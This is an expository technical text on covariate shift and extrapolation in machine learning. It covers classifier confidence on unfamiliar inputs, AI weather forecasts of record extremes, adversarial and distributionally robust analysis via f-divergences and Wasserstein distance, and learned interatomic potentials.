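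Output type helps explain why regression differs from classification, but not why the two findings about classifiers differ, since classifiers can output a confidence of 100%. Normalization accounts for part of that difference. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2024) shows that layer normalization, which rescales the features of each input separately, bounds the class scores and so keeps confidence from getting arbitrarily close to 100%. Batch normalization, which uses averages from the training data, doesn't. Even with layer normalization, the scores can be far apart, and a gap of 10 is enough for 99.995% confidence. Normalization isn't necessary for the drift either, since Kang and colleagues found similar internal trends in networks with layer normalization, batch normalization or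 neither.

The kind of shift seems to matter more. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by α multiplies every class score by α. If an unfamiliar image produces two class scores only 0.1 apart, the confidence is 52%, close to the constant guess for two equally common classes. Multiplying that input by 100 widens the gap to 10, which makes the prediction nearly certain. The same network's predictions therefore move toward the constant guess when inputs become unfamiliar but stay the same size, and toward certainty when inputs grow. Kang and colleagues' theory excludes growing inputs by assuming that no input has a norm above 1.

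Hein and colleagues' digit network showed both behaviors. Its average confidence fell from 99.1% on real digits to 46.3% on smoothed noise, but multiplying unsmoothed noise by 1.5 was typically enough to produce near-certain predictions.

The higher the input dimension, the less a random change to the input typically affects a linear score. If the score's weight vector has length 1, moving the input one unit along that vector changes the score by 1 in any dimension. Moving it one unit in a random direction typically changes the score by about 0.7 in two dimensions, but by about 0.02 in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Most ways of making an image unusual therefore barely move it along any one direction that the classifier relies on.

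### Regression networks and trees

In regression, the last region of a ReLU network produces a straight line. Rocha and colleagues trained small ReLU, sigmoid and GELU networks on y = x² for x between −3 and 3, and all three fitted that range almost exactly. The curve's slope at the edge is 6, so a ReLU network that fits the curve well predicts about 6x − 9 beyond x = 3. At x = 6 this is 27, while the true value is 36, and the error grows as (x − 3)². The sigmoid network leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU common in language models, behaved like ReLU. The GELU network predicted 1,100 at x = 200 and 1,180 at x = −200, where the true value is 40,000.

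A ReLU network's straight-line continuation can be accurate. When trained on y = |x|, the network predicts almost perfectly at any distance, provided its training data covers both sides of the corner at 0, because the true function consists of two straight pieces.

Decision trees, another common type of model, give flat predictions far from their training data instead of continuing a slope. A regression tree splits the inputs by a series of thresholds and predicts the average training outcome in each resulting group, or leaf. Beyond the outermost threshold, the tree repeats its value at the edge of the data however far the input moves. A tree trained on the same parabola could never predict more than 9. Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, note that these flat predictions are often overconfident. When an input falls outside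 the range of a leaf's training inputs, their method switches to a statistical model that continues the local trend and reports growing uncertainty.

Far from its training data, a classification tree predicts the class proportions of its outermost leaf, so its confidence does not rise with distance as a ReLU network's does. This limits spurious response but not unlearned signal. In the two-covariate example, a tree cannot split on x2 because every training value of x2 is 0, so it makes the same prediction at (1, 0) and (1, 3), as the linear model does.

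### Inputs chosen by search

Adversarial inputs can be an exception to this drift. Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits with a standard attack that moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the classifier's loss. The altered digits were less familiar than ordinary test digits by the researchers' score, but the predictions were farther from the optimal constant. The features were also larger than normal at every layer. A likely reason is that the attack pushes features toward the directions that the weights pass on, while a natural change mostly misses those directions.

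The same thing happens when the search starts far from any real image. Hein and colleagues started from noise images and searched nearby for the image that the network classified with the highest confidence, changing each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They repeated the test on networks trained to assign equal probability to every class on noise. The table gives average confidence in percent.

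| Training images | Ordinary network, noise | Ordinary network, searched noise | Network trained on noise, noise | Network trained on noise, searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 46.3 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 10.2 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 72.0 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 94.6 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 82.5 | 100.0 | 10.0 | 98.5 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 61.4 | 100.0 | 1.0 | 98.5 |

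On plain noise, the networks in the last two columns have the lowest possible confidence, but in three of the four cases a short search finds nearby images on which they are almost certain. Training on noise images found by such a search instead reduced average confidence on these kinds of images to between 1.3% and 16.2%, but the test used a search of the same size as in training. Scaling the input could still make these networks 99.9% confident, though it usually took a larger factor.

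High responses to strange inputs can also occur without an adversary. One network tested by Kang and colleagues estimated people's ages from photographs. Its predictions drifted toward the constant when the images were blurry, but speckled noise raised the estimated ages and moved them away from it. Kang and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An adversary who knew this would add speckles rather than blur. Average behavior under natural shift is therefore a poor guide to the worst inputs, which may be rare in natural samples but still easy to find.

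### Weather beyond the record

Weather forecasting is a large natural test of regression on unfamiliar inputs, because the true outcome is known within days. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, mostly from ERA5, a reconstruction of the global atmosphere. Physics-based models instead solve equations that hold equally well for weather nobody has seen before.

The most direct way to test extrapolation is to control what is in the training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025), Sun and colleagues removed all Category 3 to 5 cyclones from the training data of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, then tested it on Category 5 storms. Its forecasts of everyday weather were about as good as before, but it could not forecast the strongest storms accurately. When they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, the model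 could still forecast strong storms there with some skill, apparently because it had learned from those in other basins.

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026), Zhang and colleagues examined forecasts of weather after 2017 that broke local heat, cold or wind records from 1979 to 2017. Three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. The leading European physics-based model did better.

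Part of this pattern would appear even in the best possible forecast. The AI models each produced a single forecast and were trained to minimize squared error, which pushes forecasts toward the mean of the possible outcomes. Suppose that, two days ahead, the expected temperature is 38°C, with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and the local record is 40°C. The best forecast under squared error is 38°C. If the record is broken, that forecast is at least 2 degrees too low, and if the temperature reaches 43°C, it is 5 degrees too low. The error grows with the margin above the record even though the forecast makes the best possible use of the evidence. A single run of a physics-based model does not shrink toward the mean like this. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) corrected all the forecasts with the same statistical method before comparing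 them, and found GraphCast and FuXi the most informative in most settings, including at record thresholds.

Newer AI weather models produce an ensemble, a set of forecasts representing the range of possible outcomes. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two such models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, on forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every member of the European physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. On records, the typical error of the ensemble average was 2.8–4.1 degrees for the physics-based model and 1.4–2.9 degrees for the AI models. A simple statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble eliminated the AI models' advantage on both measures, but the AI models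 still performed better on scores that also penalize false alarms.

In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) compared four AI ensembles with one physics-based ensemble, using a score that covers only the part of each forecast beyond the local record. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles' errors were 18–34% lower for heat and 34–41% lower for cold. At ten days, the advantage narrowed to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. Three of the four also did better on wind records at every lead time, while the fourth had a 29% larger error at two days. For heat, at least half of each model's improvement came from fewer false alarms, and for WeatherNext 2 nearly all of it did. Fewer false alarms are a real improvement, but they don't show that the model predicts record heat better when it occurs.

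The choice of reference data also affects these rankings. The two standard estimates of past weather, ERA5 and the starting conditions of the European forecasts, differ on which records were broken. For 2022, they contain about 623,000 and 796,000 record-breaking cases respectively, but only 317,000 appear in both. Wessel and colleagues used the European starting conditions as their reference, but the AI models' advantage was inconsistent when measured against ERA5. The AI models did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, though by a smaller margin than in the main comparison. 50–52% of station records were above every AI forecast, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based ensemble.

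The finding that physics-based models predict records better no longer holds for heat and cold when they are compared with the newer ensembles. For wind, the results are mixed. Neither evaluation retrained a model without extremes, so they do not overturn what Sun and colleagues found for FourCastNet. Predicting local records is also limited evidence of extrapolation because, as Van Velthoven and colleagues point out, global training data may include similar conditions from elsewhere.

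AI weather models can predict a cyclone's position well and still underestimate its winds. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, October 2026) covers 178 storms of at least hurricane strength from 2021–2023 and 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared. But its peak winds were too weak at short and intermediate lead times, while the physics-based ensemble's average stayed within 10% of the reference. The AI models' winds resembled those in ERA5, which understates cyclone winds, so the weak winds may come partly from training on wind speeds that were too low rather than from extrapolation.

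A model that forecasts the next few days well can still get the frequency of extremes wrong. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, trained an AI model on 100 years of simulated climate and used it to generate 50,000 heat-wave seasons. It got the frequency of heat waves wrong even for events expected about once a decade, though the training data should have contained about ten of them. The model still predicted well which physics-based simulations were heading for extreme heat. By duplicating those simulations and stopping others, the researchers accurately estimated the frequency of once-in-50,000-years heat waves from 400 runs at a time.

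All of these tests used natural weather that nobody had chosen to make a model fail. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, came closer to choosing inputs that way, although they were looking for plausible disasters rather than errors. They used an AI weather model to search for small changes to the initial state of Hurricane Fiona, which had moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. In the altered forecast, Fiona followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy, which struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. Since the altered storm never happened, the forecast can't be checked against observations. The nearest substitute would be a physics-based simulation from the same starting point.

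## Which shifts the adversary may make: reweighting or moving the data

In the two-covariate example, the model's expected squared loss is x2² + 1, so an adversary with no limits could make the loss arbitrarily large by moving x2 further from zero. Researchers therefore limit the adversary, usually by capping the distance between the original input distribution and the shifted one. The choice of distance measure determines which inputs the adversary can reach.

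### Reweighting inputs already seen

The *f-divergences* are a family of distances that compare how often each input occurs under the two distributions. Each one takes the ratio r of an input's new probability to its old one, applies a convex function f with f(1) = 0, and averages the result over the old distribution. The best-known is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which uses f(r) = r log r.

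On the original training data, where x2 is always 0, a KL budget doesn't help the adversary, because every input has an expected loss of 1 and so every reweighted average is also 1. Suppose instead that the laboratory keeps the learned model, θ0 = (1, 0), and applies it to three equally common inputs with x2 equal to 0, 1 and 2. Their expected losses are 1, 2 and 5, with an average of 2.7.

The adversary can now raise the average loss by making the third input more common. The most damaging weights are proportional to exp(loss/τ), where τ shrinks as the budget grows. At τ = 2, the three inputs have shares of 10%, 16% and 74%, the average loss is 4.1, and the KL divergence is 0.35. Putting all the weight on the third input increases the KL divergence to log 3, or about 1.10, and the average loss to 5, which no larger budget can exceed.

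Boosting, a method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one, uses similar weights. After each round, it increases the weight of examples that the combination still gets wrong, so the next weak classifier concentrates on them. Liang describes boosting as a game in which the weights on the examples change under a KL penalty but the examples themselves do not.

Some f-divergences do let the adversary reach new inputs. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) explains that this depends on how fast f grows. If f(r) grows faster than r, as it does for KL, then putting any probability on a new input makes the divergence infinite. Total variation uses f(r) = |r − 1|/2, which grows only in proportion to r. A total variation budget of 0.1 therefore lets the adversary move a tenth of the probability anywhere, and moving it to x2 = 1,000 uses no more of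 the budget than moving it to x2 = 3. Researchers who use such divergences often rule out new inputs explicitly.

### Why reweighting does little for classifiers

*Distributionally robust optimization* fits a model to the worst distribution within the budget, in the hope that it will cope with real shifts. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, proved that with f-divergence budgets, this method tends to produce a classifier that is optimal for the training distribution, much as ordinary training does.

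With 0–1 loss, each prediction is either right or wrong, so a reweighting adversary can raise the error rate only by shifting weight from correctly classified examples to misclassified ones. For a given KL budget, the worst-case error rate therefore depends only on the ordinary error rate. With a budget of 0.5, an ordinary error rate of 10% becomes about 50%, and 20% becomes about 66%. The classifier with the lower ordinary error also has the lower worst-case error, unless both worst cases are 100%.

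The conclusion is similar for logistic loss. With unlimited data and no restriction on the classifier's form, the robust classifier picks the same class as the Bayes-optimal one wherever the adversary leaves any weight. With finite data, robust training amounts to ordinary training with a steeper loss, which makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers. In regression, training and testing use the same loss, so the steeper loss can make the model truly more robust, but outliers can still distort the fit.

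Hu and colleagues tested this with linear classifiers on eight datasets. Robust training gave a higher ordinary error than standard training on all eight, sometimes only slightly. They then restricted the adversary to reweighting whole groups of examples, such as classes. On a letter-recognition dataset, training against this weaker adversary reduced the worst-case error under changed class proportions from 36.6% to 22.5%, while ordinary error rose from 14.3% to 19.3%. Worst-case error was lower than under standard training on seven of the eight datasets and about the same on the other.

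The unrestricted adversary in these results reweights pairs of inputs and outcomes, so it can make an unlucky outcome more common at a given input. That is concept shift, which goes beyond covariate shift. An adversary that can reweight only the inputs can change the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose two classifiers give opposite answers on each of three equally common inputs. The first is wrong 60%, 60% and 35% of the time, and the second 40%, 40% and 65%. The second has the lower average error, 48% against 52%, but an adversary that can put all the weight on one input can raise its error to 65%, and the first classifier's only to 60%. The theorem about 0–1 loss therefore does not carry over to pure covariate shift.

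### Paying for distance

The Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart inputs are. The version used here, W₂, is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The adversary can move inputs to places where there are no data, provided the moves are short enough on average. On the original training data, a budget of W₂ ≤ 3 is enough to move every x2 from 0 to 3, which raises the expected loss from 1 to 10.

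There are infinitely many candidates for the worst distribution, but the dual form of the optimization problem reduces the search to a separate problem for each input. Liang sets out this reduction, following Sinha and colleagues.

1. Let L(x) be the model's expected loss at x, with outcomes drawn from the true relation. The adversary wants a distribution ν that makes the average of L as high as possible while staying within W₂ distance ρ of the original distribution μ.
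2. Replace the fixed limit with a price λ. The adversary now maximizes the average of L over ν, minus (λ/2)(W₂² − ρ²). For any price, the result is at least as high as the true worst case, because a distribution within the limit earns a bonus rather than a penalty.
3. Describe ν by where each input goes. Moving x to x′ contributes L(x′) and costs (λ/2)‖x′ − x‖².
4. Nothing now links one input's move to another's, so the adversary can choose the best x′ for each x separately.

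Under mild conditions, the lowest result over all prices equals the true worst case:

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ²/2 + average over x of max over x′ [L(x′) − (λ/2)‖x′ − x‖²] }.

In the running example, changing x1 costs something and gains nothing, so the adversary changes only x2 and maximizes

x2′² + 1 − (λ/2)(x2′ − x2)².

Setting the slope, 2x2′ − λ(x2′ − x2), to zero gives

x2′ = λx2/(λ − 2).

A penalty weight of λ = 4 doubles x2, and λ = 3 triples it. This solution is a maximum only if λ is above 2. At lower values, the loss grows faster than the penalty for moving, so the adversary always gains by moving farther and the problem is unbounded.

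The table shows what both kinds of adversary do to the three inputs.

| x2 | Expected loss | Share after reweighting (τ = 2) | x2 after moving (λ = 3) | Expected loss after moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 16% | 3 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 74% | 6 | 37 |

Moving the inputs raises the average loss to 16, compared with 4.1 for reweighting. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the moves are measured by W₂ distance (about 2.6) and the reweighting by KL divergence (0.35), which are in different units. But reweighting can't raise the average above 5, the highest loss among the original inputs, whereas moving the inputs can raise it to any value if the Wasserstein budget is large enough.

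The first input stays at x2 = 0 in the table, although a budget of 3 was enough to move all the training inputs away from 0. These results are consistent because, when every input starts at 0, the multiplier in the dual form is exactly 2. The gain from any move along x2 then equals the penalty for it, so the formula no longer determines where the inputs move.

How far each input moves depends on the shape of the loss. *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift* (Cheng, Zhu and Xie, 2026) works through a case where the loss is the input's first coordinate. Every input then moves the same distance, 1/λ in the notation used here, so the distribution shifts along that coordinate without changing shape. With squared loss, the inputs that the model predicts worst move farthest. At λ = 3, the loss minus the penalty for moving the inputs is 3x2² + 1 instead of x2² + 1, so training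 against this adversary works like an extra penalty on the model.

*Fast Distributionally Robust Learning with Variance Reduced Min-Max Optimization* (2021) compared training against the two kinds of adversary. Both methods had a lower worst-case logistic loss than ordinary training under either kind of test shift. Under large Wasserstein test shifts, training against Wasserstein shifts did much better than training against an f-divergence. The success of f-divergence training is consistent with the negative result of Hu and colleagues, which concerns the error rate rather than the logistic loss.

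### Small steps and standard attacks

At a high price, moves are short, and the best one is close to (1/λ)∇L(x), a small step in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. At λ = 100 in the running example, the exact solution multiplies x2 by 1.0204 and the approximate step multiplies it by 1.02. Liang studies an adversary who repeats such steps:

x_{t+1} = x_t + γ∇L(x_t),

where γ is the step size. As γ shrinks to zero, each input follows a continuous path with velocity ∇L(x). The distribution of the inputs then follows a *Wasserstein gradient flow*. Its density p_t satisfies

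∂p_t/∂t + ∇·(p_t ∇L) = 0,

which means that probability travels with the inputs and none appears or disappears on the way.

In the running example, the velocity along x2 is 2x2, so x2 grows exponentially as e^(2t). With γ = 0.1, each step multiplies x2 by 1.2, and six steps roughly triple it. A single move with the corresponding penalty, λ = 10, multiplies it by only 1.25. Repeated steps go farther because the penalty applies to the distance from the latest position, not from the original one, so the number of steps becomes the main limit on how far an input moves. An input at exactly x2 = 0 never moves, because its velocity is 0. With a regression loss, the other inputs eventually move toward what the model gets wrong, and with a classification loss, they move toward confident errors.

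Standard attacks on neural networks also follow the gradient of the loss. The fast gradient sign method moves every coordinate of an input up or down by a fixed amount ε, according to the sign of the gradient. An iterated version takes many smaller steps and brings the input back within ε of the original after each one. *Adversarial flows* (Weigand, Roith and Burger, 2024) proves that, for suitable sequences of shrinking step sizes, the iterated attack approaches a flow that raises the loss as fast as possible under a speed limit.

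Unlike Liang's flow, this one limits the speed of each coordinate separately, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves at full speed. If the gradient is (3, 0.1), the sign method moves both coordinates at the same speed, while the Wasserstein gradient flow moves the first coordinate 30 times as fast as the second.

A more important difference is that the standard attack keeps the original label. Take the training input (1, 0), and suppose noise made its recorded outcome 0.5 instead of 1. The learned model's squared loss is then (x1 − 0.5)². This doesn't depend on x2, so the attack increases only x1, the one direction in which the model is right. With ε = 0.3, the input moves to (1.3, 0) and the measured loss rises from 0.25 to 0.64, even though the true mean outcome there is 1.3, as the model predicts.

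### What the adversary has to know

To find the direction in which the model is wrong, the adversary needs the true relation. For squared loss, the gradient is

∇L(x) = 2⟨x, θ* − θ0⟩(θ* − θ0),

which contains the true parameter θ*. The gradient for classification likewise contains the true probability σ(⟨x, θ*⟩). In Liang's analysis the adversary has this information, but a real attacker usually has the learned model at best. Anyone who knew θ* could also simply use it in place of the learned model.

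An attacker who can run trials at chosen inputs could estimate the gradient instead. At x2 = 1 in the running example, the slope of the expected loss along x2 is 2. If the noise is normal, an attacker who compares squared errors at x2 = 0.5 and x2 = 1.5 needs 56 pairs of trials to estimate this slope with a standard error of 0.5. Estimating the slope along each covariate in turn multiplies the number of trials by the number of covariates. Some attackers have an easier job because they already know the true outcome. A spammer, for example, knows that a reworded message is still spam and only has to find out how the filter classifies it.

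Reweighting requires less knowledge than moving the data, because the inputs already have recorded outcomes. The adversary can use these to calculate the model's loss on each example without knowing θ*, although a single noisy outcome gives only a rough estimate of the expected loss at that input.

The fully informed adversary is therefore most useful for finding the worst case. No attacker limited to covariate shifts within the same budget can do more damage than the dual form gives, and one who doesn't know where the model is wrong may do much less.

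### The game between model and inputs

So far the model has stayed fixed while the inputs moved. If the learner can respond, the problem becomes a game in which the learner chooses a parameter θ to lower the expected loss and the adversary chooses an input distribution μ to raise it. *An Adversarial View of Covariate Shift and A Minimax Approach*, a chapter by Globerson, Teo and colleagues in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, takes a similar view.

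An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing alone. Liang shows that the Bayes-optimal model is an equilibrium choice for the learner, because it stays optimal however the inputs shift. If U(θ, μ) is the expected loss of θ under μ, then for every θ

max over μ of U(θ, μ) ≥ max over μ of U(θ*, μ).

In the regression example, the true parameter (1, 1) has an expected loss of 1 at every input, so the adversary can't raise the loss by moving the inputs. For any other parameter, an adversary with an unlimited budget can make the loss arbitrarily large.

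In classification, the adversary can still raise the Bayes-optimal model's expected logistic loss by concentrating the inputs where x1 + x2 = 0. Both outcomes are equally likely there, and the loss reaches its maximum of log 2, or about 0.69. The parameter (0, 0), which predicts a probability of 50% for every input, has this same expected loss everywhere. Its worst case therefore equals that of the true parameter, and both are equilibrium choices. If the adversary has no budget constraint, minimizing the worst-case logistic loss can select a model that has learned nothing as readily as the true one.

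A wrong model can also be part of an equilibrium if the adversary's options are too narrow. Suppose the learned regression parameter is θ0 = (1, 0) and all the original training inputs have x2 = 0. If the adversary can only reweight these inputs, it can't raise the loss above 1, and no other parameter can bring the loss below 1. Neither side can improve, even though θ0 is wrong about x2. If the adversary can move inputs away from x2 = 0, it can raise the loss of θ0 above 1.

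### Computing worst-case distributions

For most models, no formula gives the best destination for each input, so researchers search for it numerically. Sinha and colleagues studied an algorithm that holds the model fixed while it searches for the best x′ for each training input, then updates the model and repeats. This produces moved copies of only the training inputs, and each new input requires another search.

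Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, instead train a neural network as a *transport map*, a function that gives a destination for any input. If the original distribution has a density, restricting the adversary to such maps does not lower the worst case. Each training input starts with a copy v at the same place, and each round of the algorithm has three steps:

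1. The copies move a small step in the direction that increases the loss minus the moving cost.
2. The model's parameters move a small step in the direction that reduces the average loss on the copies.
3. The network adjusts its map to send each original input x closer to its copy v.

In the running example, with the model fixed at θ0 and λ = 3, the first step updates the copy's second coordinate by v ← v + η(3x2 − v), where η is the step size. With x2 = 1 and η = 0.5, v goes from 1 to 2, 2.5 and 2.75, approaching the exact answer of 3.

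Cheng and colleagues proved that bringing the gradients for both sides down to about ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε². At that point neither side gains much from a small change, but the adversary may have missed a worse shift farther away. One version of the proof assumes that each input has a unique best destination, which isn't true in the running example when λ is below 2.

They first tested the approach on a simulated regression problem with 200 inputs and two covariates. Because they had specified the true response, they could calculate the correct loss wherever an input moved. With a movement penalty of λ = 2, their algorithm reached the same solution as the older one, using 751 gradient evaluations for the moved inputs instead of 1,078. With smaller penalties, the inputs moved farther, as expected.

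They also applied the method to handwritten digits and small color photographs. Distances between pixel values are a poor measure of visual similarity, so they moved the images in a compressed representation from another neural network, with 32 numbers for each digit and 256 for each photograph. They fitted the digit map to 1,000 training images and applied it to test images. In the examples they show, the map gradually changed a digit's shape until the classifier assigned it to a different class. Once fitted, the map can produce more such examples without a new search.

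The moved images in these experiments kept their original class labels. After changes this large, some of those labels may be wrong, as some were for the digits that Tramèr and colleagues edited. Someone would have to relabel the moved images before treating the result as a covariate shift.

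## Regression: the adversary moves toward what the model has wrong

Liang proves that an adversary who repeatedly follows the gradient of a linear regression model's expected loss pushes inputs toward the error direction, θ* − θ0. Liang also proves that these shifted inputs can help the learner. If someone measures their true outcomes, one more training step on that data almost eliminates the model's error.

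### Why the inputs line up

Write d for θ* − θ0. The *excess loss* at x, the part that a better model could avoid, is ⟨x, d⟩², and the adversary's gradient step is

x_{t+1} = x_t + 2γ⟨x_t, d⟩d.

Every step is a multiple of d, so the part of the input perpendicular to d never changes. Taking the inner product of both sides with d gives

⟨x_{t+1}, d⟩ = (1 + 2γ‖d‖²)⟨x_t, d⟩.

Each step therefore multiplies the component along d by the same factor greater than 1, so that component eventually becomes much larger than the rest of the input, however small it was at the start.

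In the two-covariate example, d is (0, 1). With a step size of γ = 0.25, each step multiplies x2 by 1.5 and leaves x1 unchanged. The table tracks an input that starts at (1, 0.01). The cosine measures the input's alignment with the error direction, from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel).

| Steps | x2 | Cosine with error direction | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.0001 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.006 |
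| 10 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| 15 | 4.4 | 0.975 | 20 |
| 20 | 33 | 0.9995 | 1,107 |

The cosine barely changes in the first five steps. Once the input is nearly aligned, each step divides the remaining gap between the cosine and 1 by about 1.5², or 2.25. Liang's theorem gives the corresponding exponential rate for any number of covariates, even infinitely many. If the starting component along d were a hundred times smaller, alignment would take only about 11 more steps. An input that starts with a negative component ends up along −d, where the model's error is just as large.

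The proof uses power iteration, a standard method that repeatedly multiplies a vector by a matrix to find the direction the matrix stretches most. Statisticians use the same procedure to find the main direction of variation in a dataset.

Liang also simulated the process with 200 covariates. The true weights were 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/200, and the training inputs came from a randomly chosen 100-dimensional subspace. Liang rescaled every input to length 1 and projected it onto the plane that contains θ0 and d. By step 40, every projected point was at the unit vector along d or −d. Since the projected points still had length 1, the inputs had no component in the other 198 dimensions.

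### One step of learning on the shifted inputs

Liang next lets the learner respond. After rescaling the shifted inputs to length 1, Liang draws new outcomes for them from the true relation. The learner starts from θ0 and takes one gradient step on the squared loss over n of these examples:

θ1 = θ0 + 2η · average of (y − ⟨x, θ0⟩)x,

where η is the learner's step size. Suppose the alignment is complete. The model's error y − ⟨x, θ0⟩ is then ‖d‖ plus noise at inputs along d, and −‖d‖ plus noise at inputs along −d. Multiplying by x gives d plus noise in both cases. With η = 1/2, the learner therefore adds d to θ0 and arrives at θ*, apart from noise that shrinks as 1/√n.

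In the running example, the rescaled inputs are (0, 1) and (0, −1). The learned model predicts 0 at both, while the mean outcomes are 1 and −1. After 100 measurements, the learner's step changes the second weight from 0 to 1, give or take 0.1, and leaves the first weight at 1. No number of measurements at the laboratory's usual temperature could have corrected the second weight.

Partial alignment helps much less. If every input followed the path in the table, the learner's step would give weights of (1.43, 0.25) after 10 of the adversary's steps and (1.03, 1.00) after 20, ignoring noise. After 10 steps, the inputs still have a large x1, so the learner's gradient step assigns part of the error to the weight on x1 and changes it, even though it was already right.

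A short calculation explains why damage and information go together here. Take any input x of length 1 and measure outcomes there often enough to average out the noise. The learner's step then reduces the squared error in the weights, ‖θ* − θ‖², by exactly ⟨x, d⟩². This is also the excess loss at x, so the unit-length input where the model does worst is the one from which the learner gains most. (With logistic loss, the two come apart.)

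Liang describes the shifted inputs as an optimal covariate design, a term from experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with choosing where to take measurements. The theorem establishes this optimality under narrow conditions. The adversary takes infinitely many steps before the number of measurements grows, and the learner's step size of 1/2 works only because the inputs have length 1. After 20 of the adversary's steps, the unscaled input is (1, 33), and a learner using the same step size would overshoot to weights of about (34, 1,106). Liang rescales the inputs for mathematical convenience, but a real experimenter might prefer not to, because measuring one outcome at (0, 33) gives the second weight with a standard error of 0.03, compared with 1 at (0, 1).

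The design is good for correcting θ0, but not for learning the relation from scratch. A classical criterion, *D-optimality*, selects inputs that maximize the determinant of XᵀX, where the rows of X are the inputs. For two weights and inputs of length 1, this means taking half the measurements along each of two perpendicular directions. If all the inputs lie on one line, the determinant is 0, the lowest possible value. A smallest-norm fit to the shifted data alone would return (0, 1), which has the correct weight for x2 but not for x1. Liang's learner avoids this only because it starts from θ0, which already contains the correct first weight.

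### Inputs that never start moving

The alignment theorem requires the starting input to have a nonzero component along d. If the model fits the training data exactly, so that θ0 agrees with θ* on the subspace the training inputs span, then d is perpendicular to that subspace and ⟨x, d⟩ = 0 at every training input. The gradient flow therefore doesn't move any of them, which is why inputs at x2 = 0 stay where they are in the running example.

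This is a problem for the theorem, because training inputs that span only part of the space are Liang's main reason for studying extrapolation. Liang also notes that a model may be wrong because its sample is finite, and this kind of error does move the inputs. Suppose noise in 10,000 measurements made the learned first weight 0.99 instead of 1. The error direction is now (0.01, 1), and the training input (1, 0) has a component of 0.01 along it. Twenty steps then take this input to about (1.3, 33), so a tiny error in a direction the data cover is enough to move inputs far in an uncovered direction, where the model's error is large.

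For the 200-dimensional simulation, Liang doesn't give the step size or explain how inputs drawn from the training subspace acquired a component along d. Rounding error in the computer's arithmetic, about one part in 10¹⁶, would have been enough if each step roughly tripled it.

An adversary who searches the whole Wasserstein ball, as in the dual form, does not get stuck. The following calculation is not in Liang's paper, but it is short. Moving a training input by a vector v raises its excess loss from 0 to ⟨v, d⟩², which is at most ‖v‖²‖d‖². A budget of W₂ ≤ ρ limits the average of ‖v‖² to ρ², so the average loss can rise by at most

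ρ²‖θ* − θ0‖².

The adversary achieves this maximum by moving every input a distance ρ along d, as in the running example with a budget of 3. It could also move one input in nine a distance of 9, which uses the same budget and raises the average loss by the same amount.

A robustness test that only follows gradients from the training inputs could therefore pass a model with a serious weakness. Adding a small random displacement before the first step would fix the test.

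### The value of fresh outcomes

The learner gains only if someone measures true outcomes at the new inputs. Otherwise, shifted inputs that arrive while the model is in use only raise its loss.

Keeping the old outcomes when the inputs move makes the training data misleading. If the learner moves every training input from (x1, 0) to (x1, 3) but keeps its original outcome, the best-fitting weights are (1, 0), the same as in the model it already had. The altered data support the wrong value for the second weight, which the original data left undetermined.

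In many applications, measuring new outcomes is slow or impossible. A doctor, for example, can't give a patient a different smoking history to see what happens. New outcomes are easier to get in simulation, because a slow but accurate calculation can supply the correct outcome at almost any input.

### Searching for uncertain molecules

In molecular dynamics, chemists simulate materials by repeatedly calculating the force on every atom and moving the atoms slightly. Quantum-mechanical calculations, usually with density functional theory (DFT), give accurate forces but are slow. A *machine-learned interatomic potential* is a regression model trained on such calculations. It predicts energies and forces from the atoms' positions much faster.

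The physics stays the same when the atoms move, so a new arrangement is a covariate shift without concept shift. *Learning atomic forces from uncertainty-calibrated adversarial attacks* (Cezar, Bodenstein and colleagues, 2025) attributes the unreliability of learned force models in use to covariate shift, citing Shimodaira for the term. Simulation can make the shift worse, because a wrongly predicted force can move the atoms into an arrangement even less like the training data.

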